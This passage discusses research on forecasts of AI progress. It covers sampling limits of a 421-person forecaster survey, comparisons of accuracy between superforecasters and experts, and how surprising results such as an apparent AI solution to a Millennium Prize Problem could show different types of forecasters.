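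Researchers could use the 421 forecasters' answers to test whether classes predict held-out forecasts, and could look for the same people in a 2026 edition. But the forecasters are a poor sample for estimating class shares. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, so sceptical types would be nearly absent. A public leaderboard gives individual scores, but fitting a latent class model would require each person's full set of answers.

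Comparisons by occupation give mixed results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions and found superforecasters and subject specialists about equally accurate overall. According to Murphy and colleagues, both groups substantially underestimated AI progress, and short-term accuracy was unrelated to long-term beliefs about the future.

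Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks the groups more sharply, finding that superforecasters and the public underestimated the past 18 months of progress most, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, the panel's median expert in 2025 expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. Todd's ranking is informal, though, since it compares public statements by company leaders with formal forecasts by everyone else. It also can't reveal types, because Todd defined the groups in advance. The piece includes some of Todd's own forecasts from the panel but reports other forecasters mostly as groups.

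Large surprises are still useful for testing types, because people with different reasons for the same forecast should react differently. In 2025 the panel's experts gave a median 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Some of the doubters wrote that current AI lacks the creativity for such problems. Others cited the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and award. If these explanations reflect two different outlooks, the people who doubted AI's creativity should now shorten their other timelines substantially, while those who cited the rules should hardly change theirs. The institute has both sets of explanations and plans to ask the panel many of its questions again.
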